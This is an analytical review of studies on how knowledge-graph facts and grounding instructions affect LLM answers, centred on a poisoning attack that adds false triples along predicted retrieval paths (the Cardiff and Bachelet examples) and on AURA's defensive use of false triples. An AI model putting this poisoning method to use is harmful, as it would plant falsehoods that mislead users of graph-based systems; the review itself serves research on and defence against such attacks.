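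The study uses 125 questions about Wikidata entities. Of these, 82 come from the LC-QuAD 2.0 benchmark and take one or two hops, and 43 come from the QALD-10 benchmark and take three or more. Each question comes with a database query that returns the right answer. Because the query identifies the triples that lead to that answer, Canedo could put them straight into the prompt without a retriever. Canedo also added true facts about nearby entities, for a subgraph of about 50 triples. The models were GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The 16 experiments had 30,841 trials in total, each one model's answer to one question.

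### The strict and permissive prompts

Besides the grounding instruction, the *strict prompt* fixes the layout of the response, which must have a short answer on a labelled line and then a list of the triples used. The *permissive prompt*, which lets the model add its own knowledge, leaves the layout open. These are the average F1 scores:

| Facts in the prompt | Strict prompt | Model may use its own knowledge |
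|---|---|---|
| Correct subgraph | 0.579 | 0.627 |
| Another question's subgraph | 0.005 | 0.231 |
| No facts | 0.035 | 0.299 |

The scores in the right-hand column come from two prompts. Canedo got the 0.299 with a plain request to answer to the best of the model's knowledge, not with the strict or permissive prompt. The preprint sometimes calls this score permissive, but its results table lists the permissive prompt without facts as "not run".

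With no triples (the bottom row), F1 is more than eight times higher when the instruction lets the model use what it learned in training. A second strict prompt, worded differently, gave a lower score still, 0.019. Canedo treats this as a finding about experiments, not about working systems, which normally retrieve something. But Think-on-Graph's retrieval failed for most questions in Dell'Oro's tests with GPT-4.1-nano. Under a strict instruction, a system with that failure rate would leave most of those questions unanswered, including ones the model could answer without retrieval.

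In the top row, where the facts are right, the strict prompt's deficit of about five points is an artifact of the scoring. The scoring program looks for the labelled answer line that the strict prompt requires, and tries to read free text if it finds none. This fallback recovered 76 answers, all given under the permissive prompt. The strict prompt scores 0.045 lower than the permissive one with the fallback on and 0.039 higher with it off, and both differences are statistically significant. Canedo therefore gives no estimate of how much a grounding instruction lowers scores when retrieval works, which is probably what a builder would most like to know.

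### Why a wrong subgraph lowers the score

Under the permissive prompt, F1 falls from 0.627 to 0.231 when the model gets another question's subgraph. Most of that fall is not override. A model that ignored the wrong triples completely would still lose the help of the right ones and have to answer from memory, and the best available estimate of its score from memory is 0.299. The fall therefore splits into two parts:

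$$0.627 - 0.231 = \underbrace{(0.627 - 0.299)}_{\text{lost facts: } 0.328} + \underbrace{(0.299 - 0.231)}_{\text{remainder: } 0.068}$$

The lost facts make up about 83% of the total. Only the remaining 0.068 could be harm done by the wrong triples themselves.

Even the 0.068 isn't a reliable measure of that harm, because the 0.299 and the 0.231 come from different prompts. Canedo acknowledges this but claims that the figure still bounds the size of the effect, which doesn't follow. The wrong triples lowered the score by 0.13 if the permissive prompt would have scored 0.36 without facts, but by only about 0.01 if it would have scored 0.24. Unrelated triples also rarely contain a competing answer. A model that is asked where a poet is buried and given facts about a Korean university may be distracted or respond that it can't answer, but it has no false burial place to adopt.

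Two models scored higher with a wrong subgraph than with none. GPT-5 rose from 0.334 to 0.387 and GPT-5 Mini from 0.282 to 0.356, while Claude Haiku 4.5 scored only 0.027 with the wrong subgraph. Unrelated triples are very unlikely to have given GPT-5 the answers, so the change of prompt is a more likely cause. Canedo finds this less plausible because all six models got the same prompts, but models can react differently to the same wording. The two that improved are also the only two from OpenAI. In 971 trials across the study, they used up their output limit on hidden reasoning and returned nothing, and Canedo reran those trials with a higher limit. The reruns may have raised scores more in some conditions than in others.

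### The retracted finding

Canedo's first analysis suggested that graph facts help with short questions and do harm at three and four hops. The preprint retracts this. The scores on the four-hop questions show what went wrong:

| Four-hop questions | No facts | Correct subgraph |
|---|---|---|
| Strict prompt | 0.061 | 0.208 |
| Model may use its own knowledge | 0.545 | 0.425 |

Under a strict prompt that forbids the model to use its own knowledge, adding the triples raises F1 by 0.147. The gain is 0.809 at one hop, 0.521 at two and 0.268 at three, all statistically significant. The four-hop gain is not significant, since there are only 12 four-hop questions. In the first analysis, the drop from 0.545 to 0.208 was attributed to the graph, but that comparison added the triples and introduced the strict prompt at the same time.

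This mistake is easy to make because when experimenters remove the facts for a baseline, the instruction to use only those facts no longer seems to refer to anything, so they remove it too. Canedo suspects that other published evaluations have the same flaw but has not surveyed them.

The corrected comparison also has a weakness. A model told to use only the supplied facts, and given none, will almost certainly score near zero, so any useful triples will look like a large improvement. Someone deciding whether to build such a system would want to compare it with asking the model directly. On the four-hop questions, asking directly gave much better answers than the strict prompt with triples. The retracted analysis reported this loss correctly, and its only error was attributing it to the triples.

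In the lower row of the table, the graph still seems to lower the score by 0.120, although the model may use its own knowledge in both cells. The two cells again come from different prompts, and only four of the 12 subgraphs contain the full answer. Some of the subgraphs labelled "correct" are incomplete or about the wrong entity. When the question is where the poet Alexander Pope is buried, the subgraph is about Alexander von Humboldt, the racing driver Jenson Button and others, because the entity-matching step chose the wrong Alexander. Missing answers are mostly confined to the longer questions, as 76 of the 82 LC-QuAD subgraphs contain their answers but only 16 of the 43 from QALD do. It therefore remains possible that triples worsen the answers of a model that is free to ignore them, particularly when the triples are incomplete.

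### What made no difference

As long as the triples leading to the answer stayed in the prompt, most other changes to the subgraph had no measurable effect.

**Unrelated triples.** With four of the models, Canedo kept the triples on the path to the answer and replaced up to 100% of the rest with facts from a different question's subgraph. The path took up 23 of the 50 triples on average, so at most about half of the prompt was irrelevant. F1 changed by 0.003 (95% confidence interval −0.019 to 0.031). The result was similar on the 48 questions that the models couldn't answer unaided, where memory can't have hidden any damage. The models' citations got slightly worse, with the share that matched a supplied triple falling from 0.914 to 0.888.

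Keeping the path triples together instead of shuffling them changed F1 by 0.006. On the 77 questions shared by all three subgraph sizes, F1 was 0.752 for the path alone, 0.737 for 25 triples and 0.730 for 50, and none of the differences was distinguishable from zero. Before the comparison was limited to these questions, the path alone scored 0.591 and 25 triples scored 0.737, but the program had skipped questions whose subgraphs were too small for a given size, which left easier questions in the 25-triple condition. A separate experiment that increased the number of triples from 50 to 200 also found no effect.

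Written format mattered only at one hop, as described earlier. The five formats that include relation names averaged between 0.580 and 0.589 over all questions, while the two with only code numbers averaged 0.503 and 0.495. Among the five with names, the one-hop gap shrinks to 0.021. Fewer than half of the three-hop subgraphs contained the full answer, so the format could make less difference there.

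Other instructions had small effects. When Canedo told the models to think step by step, F1 fell by 0.02 to 0.04 on questions of two to four hops. Asking for the evidence before the answer improved the citations a little and lowered F1 by 0.021.

The unrelated triples in these tests were true. If a prompt contains both (Wales, contained in, United Kingdom) and (Wales, contained in, France), the model has to choose between two answers, and an ability to ignore unrelated triples may not help it. Zhao and colleagues poisoned RoG with false triples that competed with true ones in this way.

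### Graphs the model has never seen

With a wrong subgraph, F1 averaged 0.231, but it was 0.551 on questions the model could already answer without a graph and 0.006 on the rest. The second figure was almost bound to be near zero, since in this condition a right answer nearly always has to come from memory. The 0.231 therefore depends on Wikidata's entities being well known. A company's graph of its own machines or customers holds facts that no public model has learned, so the model can't answer from memory when the retrieved triples are wrong. Canedo infers from this that private graphs are more vulnerable to such errors. However, F1 gives a refusal and a confident false answer the same score, so these figures don't show which of them a user would get.

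In *Knowledge-Graph Grounding Helps LLMs Only for Out-of-Training Knowledge*, Mandarapu and Kunkunuru (2026) invented drugs and diseases, stored facts about them in a graph and asked four OpenAI models multiple-choice questions that only the graph could answer. Without the graph, the models scored 21% to 23%, about what guessing would give with four options. With it, they scored 98.7% to 100%. Because the facts were fictional, the experiment also shows how readily models accept graph facts about things absent from their training data. Models would presumably accept a false triple about a real but private entity just as readily, though Mandarapu and Kunkunuru didn't test this.

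On ordinary medical exam questions, facts from a public biomedical graph changed the same models' accuracy by at most 3.4 percentage points. This doesn't necessarily contradict the large benefit in the Wikidata study, because the baselines differ. Mandarapu and Kunkunuru let the models use their own knowledge when they had no graph, whereas Canedo's strict baseline forbade it.

A model can sometimes guess new facts. For 13 drugs that US regulators approved in 2026, the models matched drug to disease about 84% of the time without a graph, mostly because the endings of drug names indicate what they treat. Descriptive names in a private graph might similarly help a model doubt a false triple, but serial numbers would not.

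### The comparison with prompt injection

In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in text that the model will read. According to Canedo's abstract, models don't detect a wrong subgraph, so the ability to write to a graph has "the reach of prompt injection and none of its visible signature". But the body of the preprint states that the experiment does not measure an attack. Nobody chose the wrong triples to mislead or to contradict the right answer. Swapping the whole subgraph also removed the true facts, whereas an attacker who adds a few false triples would normally leave the true ones in place.

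The claim that wrong triples go undetected is also doubtful. Canedo attributes the 0.005 score under the strict prompt to models declining to answer. That is the correct response to irrelevant facts under such an instruction, and a user would notice it. Plausible false triples might go unnoticed, but this experiment included none. The advice to control who can write to the graph is still sensible.

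### Changing the instruction with prose passages

The effect of the instruction is clearer in studies that used prose instead of triples. Wu and colleagues tested GPT-4 with three prompts, ranging from a strict instruction to adhere to the context to a looser one that let the model use its judgment. GPT-4 followed the context less often as the wording became looser.

In *FutureBench*, Lai and Huang (2026) ran a much larger test, of six models on 3,629 questions about news events. For each question, Gemini 3 Flash wrote a true passage, a false passage that supports a planted answer, and a passage without the answer. Lai and Huang then kept the passages fixed and changed the instruction. Their baseline prompt lets the model use both sources and give the answer it believes. A second prompt, Verify, instructs the model to check whether the passage is sufficient and trustworthy, then either answer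 mainly from it or abstain.

A check sounds like a safeguard, but on events from before the models' training data ended, it made matters worse:

| Model | False passage: planted answer, baseline | Verify | True passage: correct, baseline | Verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 79.9% | 86.8% | 77.4% | 55.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 80.8% | 86.8% | 82.9% | 65.0% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 82.1% | 91.6% | 84.2% | 65.8% |
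| GPT-5.1 | 42.7% | 74.8% | 92.3% | 62.5% |
| o4-mini | 33.9% | 87.0% | 85.8% | 64.2% |

For GPT-5.1, 92% of the newly adopted falsehoods replaced an answer that had been correct under the baseline prompt. With true passages, nearly all the correct answers it lost became abstentions. These results bear on the question that Canedo could not settle. Every prompt here asked for a bare answer, and a language model judged the answer's meaning, so differences in layout should matter little. An instruction to rely on the context can evidently make a model lose correct answers even when the context is right, at least if the instruction also encourages the model to abstain.

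To test which part of the Verify prompt caused the harm, Lai and Huang used 902 questions about events after the training data ended. A prompt that gave the passage priority without asking for a check raised adoption of the planted answer in all five models tested, from 82.3% to 97.3% for o4-mini. Adoption was lower with Verify, which also asks for a check, but it fell only to 95.6% for o4-mini, compared with a drop from 96.7% to 79.2% for Llama 4 Maverick. The priority rule therefore seems to cause the harm, and the check seems to partly offset it. The prompts also differ in other wording, so the comparison doesn't fully separate the two effects, and no human checked the grading.

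Another prompt warned that the passage might be deliberately misleading and told the model to give priority to its own knowledge. On the older events, this prompt restored between 82.5% and 98.9% of the correct answers that Verify had displaced, depending on the model, and accuracy with true passages stayed within a point of the baseline. On the 902 recent events, o4-mini still gave the planted answer 75.2% of the time. Even with the permissive baseline, the six models gave the planted answer between 71.6% and 94.1% of the time on recent events. A looser instruction protects a model mainly on things it already knows, and the model may know very little of what a private graph contains.

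Telling the model to abstain has a similar limit. Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, tested three small models with 3.8 to 8 billion parameters. When explicitly told to abstain, the models did so reliably if evidence was missing but still answered 41.6% of the questions with misleading context. They repeated the planted falsehood in 63% of those answers, or about a quarter of all questions with misleading context. Setiawan explains that such a prompt makes the model check whether the context is sufficient, not whether it is correct.

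The same weakness probably affects some permissive prompts for triples. *AutoGraph-R1* (2025), a system that builds graphs from text, lets the answering model use its own knowledge if the graph doesn't provide enough information. A false triple that directly answers the question would appear to provide enough information.

### An experiment that would separate instruction from content

To separate the two influences for triples, an experimenter could ask the same questions with four kinds of content:

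- **Correct:** the triples that lead to the true answer.
- **False:** the same triples with a plausible wrong answer substituted.
- **Unrelated:** the same number of triples from another question.
- **None:** a line stating that no facts are available.

Each kind would appear under a strict and a permissive instruction, making eight conditions. The two prompts should differ only in the grounding instruction and ask for the same short answer, so that the same scoring works for both. Canedo also recommends this, as well as testing the demand for evidence separately. The experimenter would sort the answers into true, planted, abstention and other, because a single F1 score merges the last three.

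Let $T(c, p)$ be the share of true answers and $P(c, p)$ the share of planted answers with content $c$ and instruction $p$. Three differences then measure three effects that the existing figures mix together:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{value of the facts} &= T(\text{correct}, p) - T(\text{none}, p),\\
\text{distraction} &= T(\text{none}, p) - T(\text{unrelated}, p),\\
\text{adoption} &= P(\text{false}, p) - P(\text{none}, p).
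\end{aligned}$$

The instruction's contribution is adoption under the strict prompt minus adoption under the permissive one. If adoption is about equal under both, the triples mislead the model whatever the instruction. If it nearly vanishes under the permissive prompt, most of the effect came from the strict instruction. The experimenter could also compute context bias under each instruction on the questions that the model gets right unaided.

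Researchers have already used parts of this design with prose. *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?* (2026) uses one template for all four kinds of content. In *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, Minder, Du and colleagues (2024) kept the question and the false context fixed and changed only whether the instruction told the model to follow the context or ignore it. They counted a pair as correct only if the model obeyed both instructions, so a model that always followed the context or always ignored it would score zero. Small Llama, Mistral and Gemma models scored 85% to 95% after fine-tuning on the task. This suggests that a model can keep both answers available and use the instruction to choose between them, although the fine-tuning makes the result a poor guide to how ordinary models behave.

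The eight conditions would also suit tests of biased triples, because BiasKG, an attack that supplies such triples, has its own prompt wording. Tests of poisoning would benefit from another condition in which the false triple appears beside the correct ones, because an attacker who can only add triples leaves the true answer in the graph.

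## How do a few false triples in a graph change an answer?

In *RAG Safety*, the main study of this question, Zhao and colleagues added false triples to parts of Freebase and left the true ones in place, so a system can still retrieve the right answer and may give it, the false one or both. In Dell'Oro's experiments, the graph no longer contained the true answer, so the model could only repeat the false one, answer from memory or do neither.

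### What the attacker knows and can do

The attacker knows which question to target and can read the whole graph, but doesn't know the right answer and can't see the retriever, the language model, the prompt or the system's output. The attacker can only add triples, partly because many public graphs require extra permissions for changing or deleting facts. Each new triple must combine entities and relations already in the graph, since a new name would be easier to spot.

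If $\hat{\mathcal{T}}$ is the set of added triples, the poisoned graph is

$$\hat{\mathcal{G}} = (\mathcal{E}, \mathcal{R}, \mathcal{T} \cup \hat{\mathcal{T}}).$$

Zhao and colleagues define the attacker's goal as a set of answers $\hat{A}$ that leaves out the correct answer $a^*$, or $a^* \notin \hat{A}$. By this demanding definition, the attack fails if the system answers "United Kingdom, France" to the Cardiff question, even though the answer is plainly worse than before.

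### How the attack builds a false path

In the first step of the attack, a general language model (GPT-4 in the experiments) proposes plausible but wrong answers, and a program matches them to entities in the graph until it has five. They should be the same type as the right answer, because a model asked for a country will probably reject a person. For Cardiff's country, the five might include France and Ireland. The attacker has no answer key and so relies on GPT-4 not to propose the right answer by accident. This assumption is more likely to hold for public facts than for a company's private ones.

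Next, the attacker has to guess which relations the retriever will follow. Zhao and colleagues thought GPT-4 a poor choice for this, since it doesn't know which relations a particular graph uses. They took the fine-tuned model that Luo and colleagues had published for RoG. Suppose that $w_1, \dots, w_n$ are the shortest relation paths between the entity in a question $q$ and the correct answer, and that $P(w_i \mid q)$ is the probability that the model writes path $w_i$ when given the question. Training makes this average as large as possible:

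$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log P(w_i \mid q).$$

RoG is also one of the four systems under attack, and it plans its retrieval with this same model. Zhao and colleagues still count the attack as black-box because the attacker never queries the running system, which is a fair definition. But against RoG, the attacker predicts what the retriever will choose using a copy of the model that makes the choice, an advantage the attacker doesn't have against the other three systems.

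The last stage completes the path. The program follows the predicted relations from the question's entity, stops one step before the end, and links the entity it has reached to a wrong answer. For a path of $l$ relations and a wrong answer $\hat{a}$, the new triple is

$$(e_{l-1},\; r_l,\; \hat{a}).$$

In the Cardiff example, this is (Wales, contained in, France).

When the graph has too few suitable entities at the next-to-last step, or none, the program picks a random entity X from the graph as a bridge and adds both links, for example (Cardiff, located in, X) and (X, contained in, France). RoG's search program checks only that a path has the right relations in the right order, so it accepts this one, though a person would find it odd.

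Each wrong answer gets up to four triples, so one question gets at most 20. The pieces of Freebase supplied with the questions average 4,228 triples for WebQSP and 4,195 for CWQ, so the attacker adds at most about 0.5%. The change is more serious than this percentage suggests, because most of the existing triples have nothing to do with the question, and along the relations that matter there may be a single true triple with several false ones beside it. When Zhao and colleagues varied the number of triples per wrong answer, the attack grew stronger up to about four and changed little after that.

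They poisoned each question's part of the graph separately, so false triples planted for one question never interfered with another question, whereas in a single shared graph they might.

### The Michelle Bachelet example

One of the poisoned questions, reworded here for clarity, is which language people speak in the place that appointed Michelle Bachelet to a government position. Bachelet is a former president of Chile, and the answer key lists Spanish, Aymara, Mapudungun, Rapa Nui and Puquina. On the original graph, RoG retrieved a path from Bachelet through her nationality to Chile and from there to Spanish, and answered "Spanish Language".

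The attacker's wrong answers were Portuguese, Italian, French, German and Dutch. RoG retrieved seven paths from the poisoned graph. One ended at Spanish and the other six ended at wrong answers. Five of those six ran through Chile, for example by the relation "languages spoken" to Italian or "official language" to Dutch. The sixth gave Bachelet German nationality and then used the true fact that people in Germany speak German. RoG's new answer was "Italian Language, German Language, French, Spanish Language".

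Scored by the usual measures, the two answers compare as follows:

| Measure | Original graph | Poisoned graph |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| Recall | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| F1 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| Hit | yes | yes |
| First answer is right | yes | no |
| Share of answers that are the attacker's | 0 | 0.75 |

Recall and Hit don't change, because Spanish is still in the list. But the user now sees three wrong languages before the right one and can't tell which is correct.

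RoG also left out Portuguese and Dutch, although it had retrieved one path to each. The number of paths doesn't explain this, since the answer included French, which also had only one path. Zhao and colleagues suspect that the model has implicit preferences among the retrieved facts, but they leave that question to later work.

### Results for the four systems

Zhao and colleagues attacked RoG, GCR, G-Retriever and SubgraphRAG on the full test sets of WebQSP and CWQ. GPT-3.5-turbo wrote the final answers for GCR and SubgraphRAG, while RoG and G-Retriever used their own fine-tuned models. For comparison, the researchers also added 20 random triples per question. To make these, they took triples about the question's entity and replaced the entity at the other end.

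Each cell gives the score in percent on the original graph, with random changes, and under attack.

| System and benchmark | F1 | Exact match | Hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoG, WebQSP | 70.3 / 67.4 / 38.1 | 45.8 / 40.9 / 8.9 | 85.9 / 84.5 / 75.6 |
| SubgraphRAG, WebQSP | 66.9 / 66.1 / 50.2 | 51.3 / 49.7 / 27.5 | 80.3 / 79.7 / 76.0 |
| G-Retriever, WebQSP | 52.4 / 52.2 / 46.3 | 31.9 / 31.6 / 25.9 | 72.4 / 72.1 / 67.4 |
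| GCR, WebQSP | 71.1 / 70.1 / 63.9 | 44.3 / 44.0 / 34.5 | 89.8 / 88.7 / 85.8 |
| RoG, CWQ | 54.9 / 49.8 / 36.5 | 47.2 / 42.9 / 26.7 | 64.9 / 56.4 / 48.0 |
| SubgraphRAG, CWQ | 49.7 / 47.4 / 41.8 | 41.6 / 39.5 / 32.9 | 56.6 / 54.1 / 50.9 |
| GCR, CWQ | 52.3 / 50.0 / 46.9 | 36.8 / 35.2 / 31.4 | 62.5 / 60.0 / 57.5 |

(G-Retriever has no CWQ row because processing that benchmark would have taken more than 100 hours.)

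On WebQSP, random changes did little harm, so these systems can tolerate 20 false triples that don't bear on the question. Unlike the random triples, the attack's triples follow relations the retriever is likely to use and end at plausible answers. The experiment doesn't show how much each difference contributes to the harm. On CWQ, the random triples did more harm and account for about half of RoG's loss in Hit.

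Zhao and colleagues call all four systems highly vulnerable. That fits RoG, which lost 46% of its F1 on WebQSP, and perhaps SubgraphRAG, which lost 25%, but G-Retriever lost only 12% and GCR 10%. The discussion in *RAG Safety* also gives SubgraphRAG's relative loss of exact match as 65% on WebQSP and 34% on CWQ, but the losses calculated from the paper's results table are 46% and 21%.

### False answers usually join the true one

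On WebQSP, the damage to RoG looks severe by exact match but fairly mild by Hit, because RoG still found most of the right answers and added false ones to them, as it did with Bachelet. Recall fell only from 76.1% to 63.9%, while precision fell from 74.0% to 34.2%, so about two thirds of an average answer list was now wrong.

Zhao and colleagues take the fall in exact match to mean that the attack corrupted about 81% of the questions RoG had answered correctly. This is accurate if an answer counts as corrupted when it includes even one wrong item. The attack was much less successful by their own formal goal, which requires the right answer to be absent. The share of questions with at least one right answer fell by about ten percentage points.

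The number of right answers also affects the score. Listing all five wrong answers along with the right ones lowers F1 to 0.29 when there is one right answer, but only to 0.80 when there are ten.

RoG's standard prompt probably contributes as well, because it asks for all possible answers, and a model that follows it will include whatever is at the end of each false path. Zhao and colleagues didn't test a prompt that asks for only one answer. That would force the model to choose, and the result could be better or worse for the user.

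The first answer RoG listed was correct for 79.6% of WebQSP questions before the attack and 48.5% after it. After the attack, the attacker's answer came first in 42.8% of cases, so someone who read only the first answer would have seen the attacker's answer almost as often as a correct one.

RoG lost more correct answers on CWQ. Recall fell from 57.6% to 43.6%, and the share of questions with any right answer fell by about a quarter. Random triples caused half of the second drop, so some of it probably comes from clutter rather than from the particular answers the attacker chose.

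### Retrieving a false triple and adopting it

A false triple changes an answer only if the retriever selects it and the answering model then uses it. Zhao and colleagues measured these two steps separately for RoG and SubgraphRAG. The retriever selected at least one false triple for more than 90% of the attacked questions. The answering models used false triples less often. For example, when SubgraphRAG had retrieved a false target for a CWQ question, it included one in its answer only about half the time.

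They also measured how prominent the attacker's answers were in each system's output:

| System | WebQSP: share of given answers | WebQSP: came first | CWQ: share of given answers | CWQ: came first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoG | 49.7% | 42.8% | 46.1% | 43.2% |
| SubgraphRAG | 27.0% | 18.9% | 30.3% | 29.0% |
| GCR | 13.5% | 14.4% | 18.4% | 19.1% |
| G-Retriever | 13.0% | 15.0% | not run | not run |

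For RoG on WebQSP, the reciprocal rank of the attacker's highest-ranked answer averaged 0.563. Reciprocal rank is at most 1, and it is 0 when a response contains none of the attacker's answers, so at least 56% of RoG's responses contained one.

These figures have no baseline from the unpoisoned graph. GPT-4 chose the wrong answers because they were easy to confuse with the right ones, so the systems might have given some of them even without the false triples.

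GCR and SubgraphRAG gave the attacker's answers more often on CWQ than on WebQSP, but their accuracy fell less on CWQ. Zhao and colleagues note this pattern without explaining it. A likely reason is that the two systems find a right answer for only about 60% of CWQ questions even with a clean graph, and accuracy doesn't fall when the attacker's answer replaces one that was already wrong.

When a false answer did get into the output, it usually made up a large part of it. Zhao and colleagues say the models either reject false content entirely or let it dominate, and suggest that models filter it out using their own knowledge. The *ClashEval* results on confidence make this plausible, but Zhao and colleagues didn't ask the models the same questions without triples, so they can't tell which false answers conflicted with what a model already knew. A model may also drop a false path because the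 path's relations don't fit the question well.

### Why GCR held up better than RoG

Zhao and colleagues think GCR held up because a general model makes its final choice, whereas RoG uses the same fine-tuned model to plan its paths and make that choice.

Their own data suggest that this explanation is at best incomplete. In a separate experiment, they kept RoG's retrieval but gave the retrieved paths to GPT-3.5-turbo, the general model that makes the final choice in GCR. RoG still lost 36% of its F1, while GCR lost 10%. Most of the difference must therefore come from what each system passes to that model.

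RoG's search program retrieves every path that matches the planned relations. The attacker uses RoG's planner to build false paths that match those relations, so almost all of them should be retrieved. GCR's small model writes out whole paths, including entity names, and keeps only a limited number. It can favor a true path over a false one with the same relations because the entities at the end seem more likely.

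This would also explain an apparent contradiction with Dell'Oro, who found that models followed altered facts more often with GCR than with RoG. In his graphs the true path no longer existed, so GCR could not favor it. If the explanation is right, false triples should appear in GCR's prompts much less often than in RoG's, but Zhao and colleagues didn't publish the retrieval rates for GCR that would settle the matter.

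Zhao and colleagues' explanation for G-Retriever is also doubtful. They suggest that false facts have less influence when the model receives them as a vector instead of text, but G-Retriever also supplies its subgraph as text. It keeps that subgraph small, so it may have retrieved fewer of the false triples.

### Are models that reason better over graphs easier to mislead?

The experiment that used GPT-3.5-turbo as an answering model in RoG compared six such models in all. Each received the same retrieved paths and nearly the same prompt.

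| Answering model | F1, clean | F1, attacked | Relative loss of F1 | Relative loss of exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B (chat version) | 41.0 | 22.8 | 44% | 97% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54.2 | 32.0 | 41% | 78% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 56.5 | 36.2 | 36% | 88% |
| DeepSeek-V3 (March 2025) | 57.7 | 33.0 | 43% | 72% |
| GPT-4 | 61.3 | 37.3 | 39% | 78% |
| RoG's fine-tuned model | 70.3 | 38.1 | 46% | 81% |

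Zhao and colleagues conclude from these results that models with stronger graph reasoning are more sensitive to poisoning. RoG's model has the best clean score and the largest loss of F1, both in points and in relative terms. But the weakest model, Llama 2, has the second-largest relative loss, at 44%, and the losses of the models in between follow no order. A model with a high clean score can also lose more points because it starts from a higher score.

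Other measures lead to a different conclusion. Llama 2 lost nearly all of its few exact matches, a larger share than any other model. The share of questions with a right first answer fell 39% for RoG's model, less than for GPT-4 (47%), DeepSeek-V3 (44%) and GPT-3.5-turbo (44%). RoG's model also kept the highest F1 of the six models under attack. Zhao and colleagues call the differences in robustness marginal, which is the better interpretation. Only one of the models had special training on graphs, so the experiment couldn't have established a general rule about such training.

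RoG would still have lost more than a third of its F1 with any of the other five answering models, so the practical result is less encouraging than the claim.

### Newer models

As of October 2026, no published study appears to have repeated this attack on current models. Recent work on graph attacks mostly tests other setups. *KEPo* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) poisons the text from which a graph is extracted. *Oracle Poisoning* (2026) covers direct edits to a graph database that AI agents query as a tool.

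Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *GraphRAG-LTM*, deleted triples instead of adding them. Using Llama 3 8B, they first reworded the questions so that the retriever missed the relevant passages, which lowered the average score from 30.8 to 14.7. Also deleting triples that linked entities across passages lowered the score only slightly more, to 13.9. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) observes that each graph attack has its own testbed and criterion of success, which makes the attacks hard to rank.

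The closest test on newer models comes from the lead author of *RAG Safety* and a partly overlapping team. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Knowledge Conflicts for Faithful LLM Reasoning*, built a benchmark called ConflictQA from WebQSP and CWQ. Each question comes with a few triples and a passage based on Wikipedia. In one condition the triples support a false answer and the passage supports the true one, and in another the roles are reversed. These are the F1 scores on 802 one-hop questions for which either source alone would be enough:

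| Model | Both sources true | False triples, true passage | True triples, false passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 90.2 | 46.7 | 68.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 90.4 | 43.6 | 66.6 |
| Mistral Large (December 2025) | 84.9 | 53.7 | 61.5 |
| GPT-4o | 88.4 | 54.4 | 70.4 |
| Qwen3 8B | 86.0 | 21.9 | 76.2 |

GPT-5.1 did worse with false triples than the older GPT-4o, so a newer model is not necessarily safer. Newer models have since overtaken these.

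*ClashEval* and Dell'Oro's thesis left open whether models rely more on a triple than on a sentence. In ConflictQA, false triples did more harm than false passages to the answers of all five models above and of four other general-purpose models, which suggests that models lean toward the triple when the two conflict. The researchers found this preference when they asked for an answer directly, but asking for step-by-step reasoning could shift models toward the text. The source of the passages may also have influenced the choice, since GPT-4o wrote the false ones and Wikipedia's editors wrote most of the true ones.

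This test does not replicate the 2025 attack. It didn't poison a graph or require a retriever to pick up the false triples, and its one-hop questions left out the true triples. The prompts held about two triples on average, so a false one was never a small minority. F1 also can't show whether GPT-5.1 abandoned the true answer or listed it with the false one, which was the main issue with RoG.

### False triples as protection against theft

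The owner of a graph can also use false triples, to protect it against theft. In *Making Theft Useless*, Wang, Lv and colleagues (2026) consider a thief who copies a company's private graph and runs it offline. Their system, AURA, mixes plausible false triples into the graph in advance, so that a stolen copy gives wrong answers. A hidden watermark wouldn't help because the owner never sees the thief's output, and encrypting the whole graph would make every query slow.

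The owner doesn't know what the thief will ask, so AURA tries to place a falsehood within reach of every fact. It looks for the smallest set of nodes $C$ such that every link in the graph has at least one end in $C$:

$$\min_{C \subseteq V} |C| \quad \text{such that } u \in C \text{ or } v \in C \text{ for every link } (u,v).$$

This problem is called minimum vertex cover. An exact solution takes too long for graphs of more than about 150,000 nodes, so AURA uses an approximate method on larger ones. It selected 19,924 nodes from a version of WebQSP's graph with 1.76 million.

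AURA then generates two kinds of falsehood around each selected node. A link-prediction model, which estimates how likely a missing triple is to be true, supplies false links such as (Titanic, directed by, Martin Scorsese). A language model invents or borrows a misleading entity, and AURA copies all the real entity's links to it. In the published example, a film called *Sinking of the Lusitania* gets James Cameron as its director. For each node, AURA tries the candidates on test questions and keeps the one that changes the meaning of the answers most. When Wang and colleagues chose candidates at random instead, the share of spoiled answers was 10% to 15% lower.

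Some of the false triples AURA plants may be true, because it chooses them by link prediction, which is normally used to find true facts missing from a graph. Its rule excludes only the answer in the triple it starts from. If a country has two official languages and the graph records one, the link-prediction model's top "false" candidate might be the other. Wang and colleagues don't report how many planted triples were true.

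Authorized users have a secret key. Every node and link in the graph, true or false, has an ordinary-looking property, such as "remark", that holds an encrypted 0 or 1. After retrieval, the owner's system decrypts these marks and discards the items marked 1. It first removes the false nodes and everything attached to them, then the remaining false links, so only true facts reach the language model. A thief sees unreadable text on every item. The method needs randomized encryption, which makes the same mark look different each time. Otherwise the graph would contain only two encrypted values, and the thief could use them to sort the items into two groups.

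With the key, the system retrieved the same facts and gave the same answers as with the original graph in every test. This is because the test system retrieved everything linked to an entity before filtering out the false triples. A system that keeps only the 50 best triples might include some false ones, which would leave it with fewer after filtering. Retrieval took 6% to 46% longer, but total time rose by only 1% to 14% because generating the answer takes most of the time.

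Without the key, the system retrieved false triples for every question. Wang and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 2 7B on four datasets. Of the questions that a model had answered correctly from the clean graph, it now answered between 94.3% and 95.6% wrongly. The accuracy of "just 5.3%" in the abstract is the share of these questions that were still answered correctly, not accuracy over all questions. The results were similar with Microsoft's GraphRAG (92% to 93%) and with LlamaIndex, another popular toolkit (93% to 97%).

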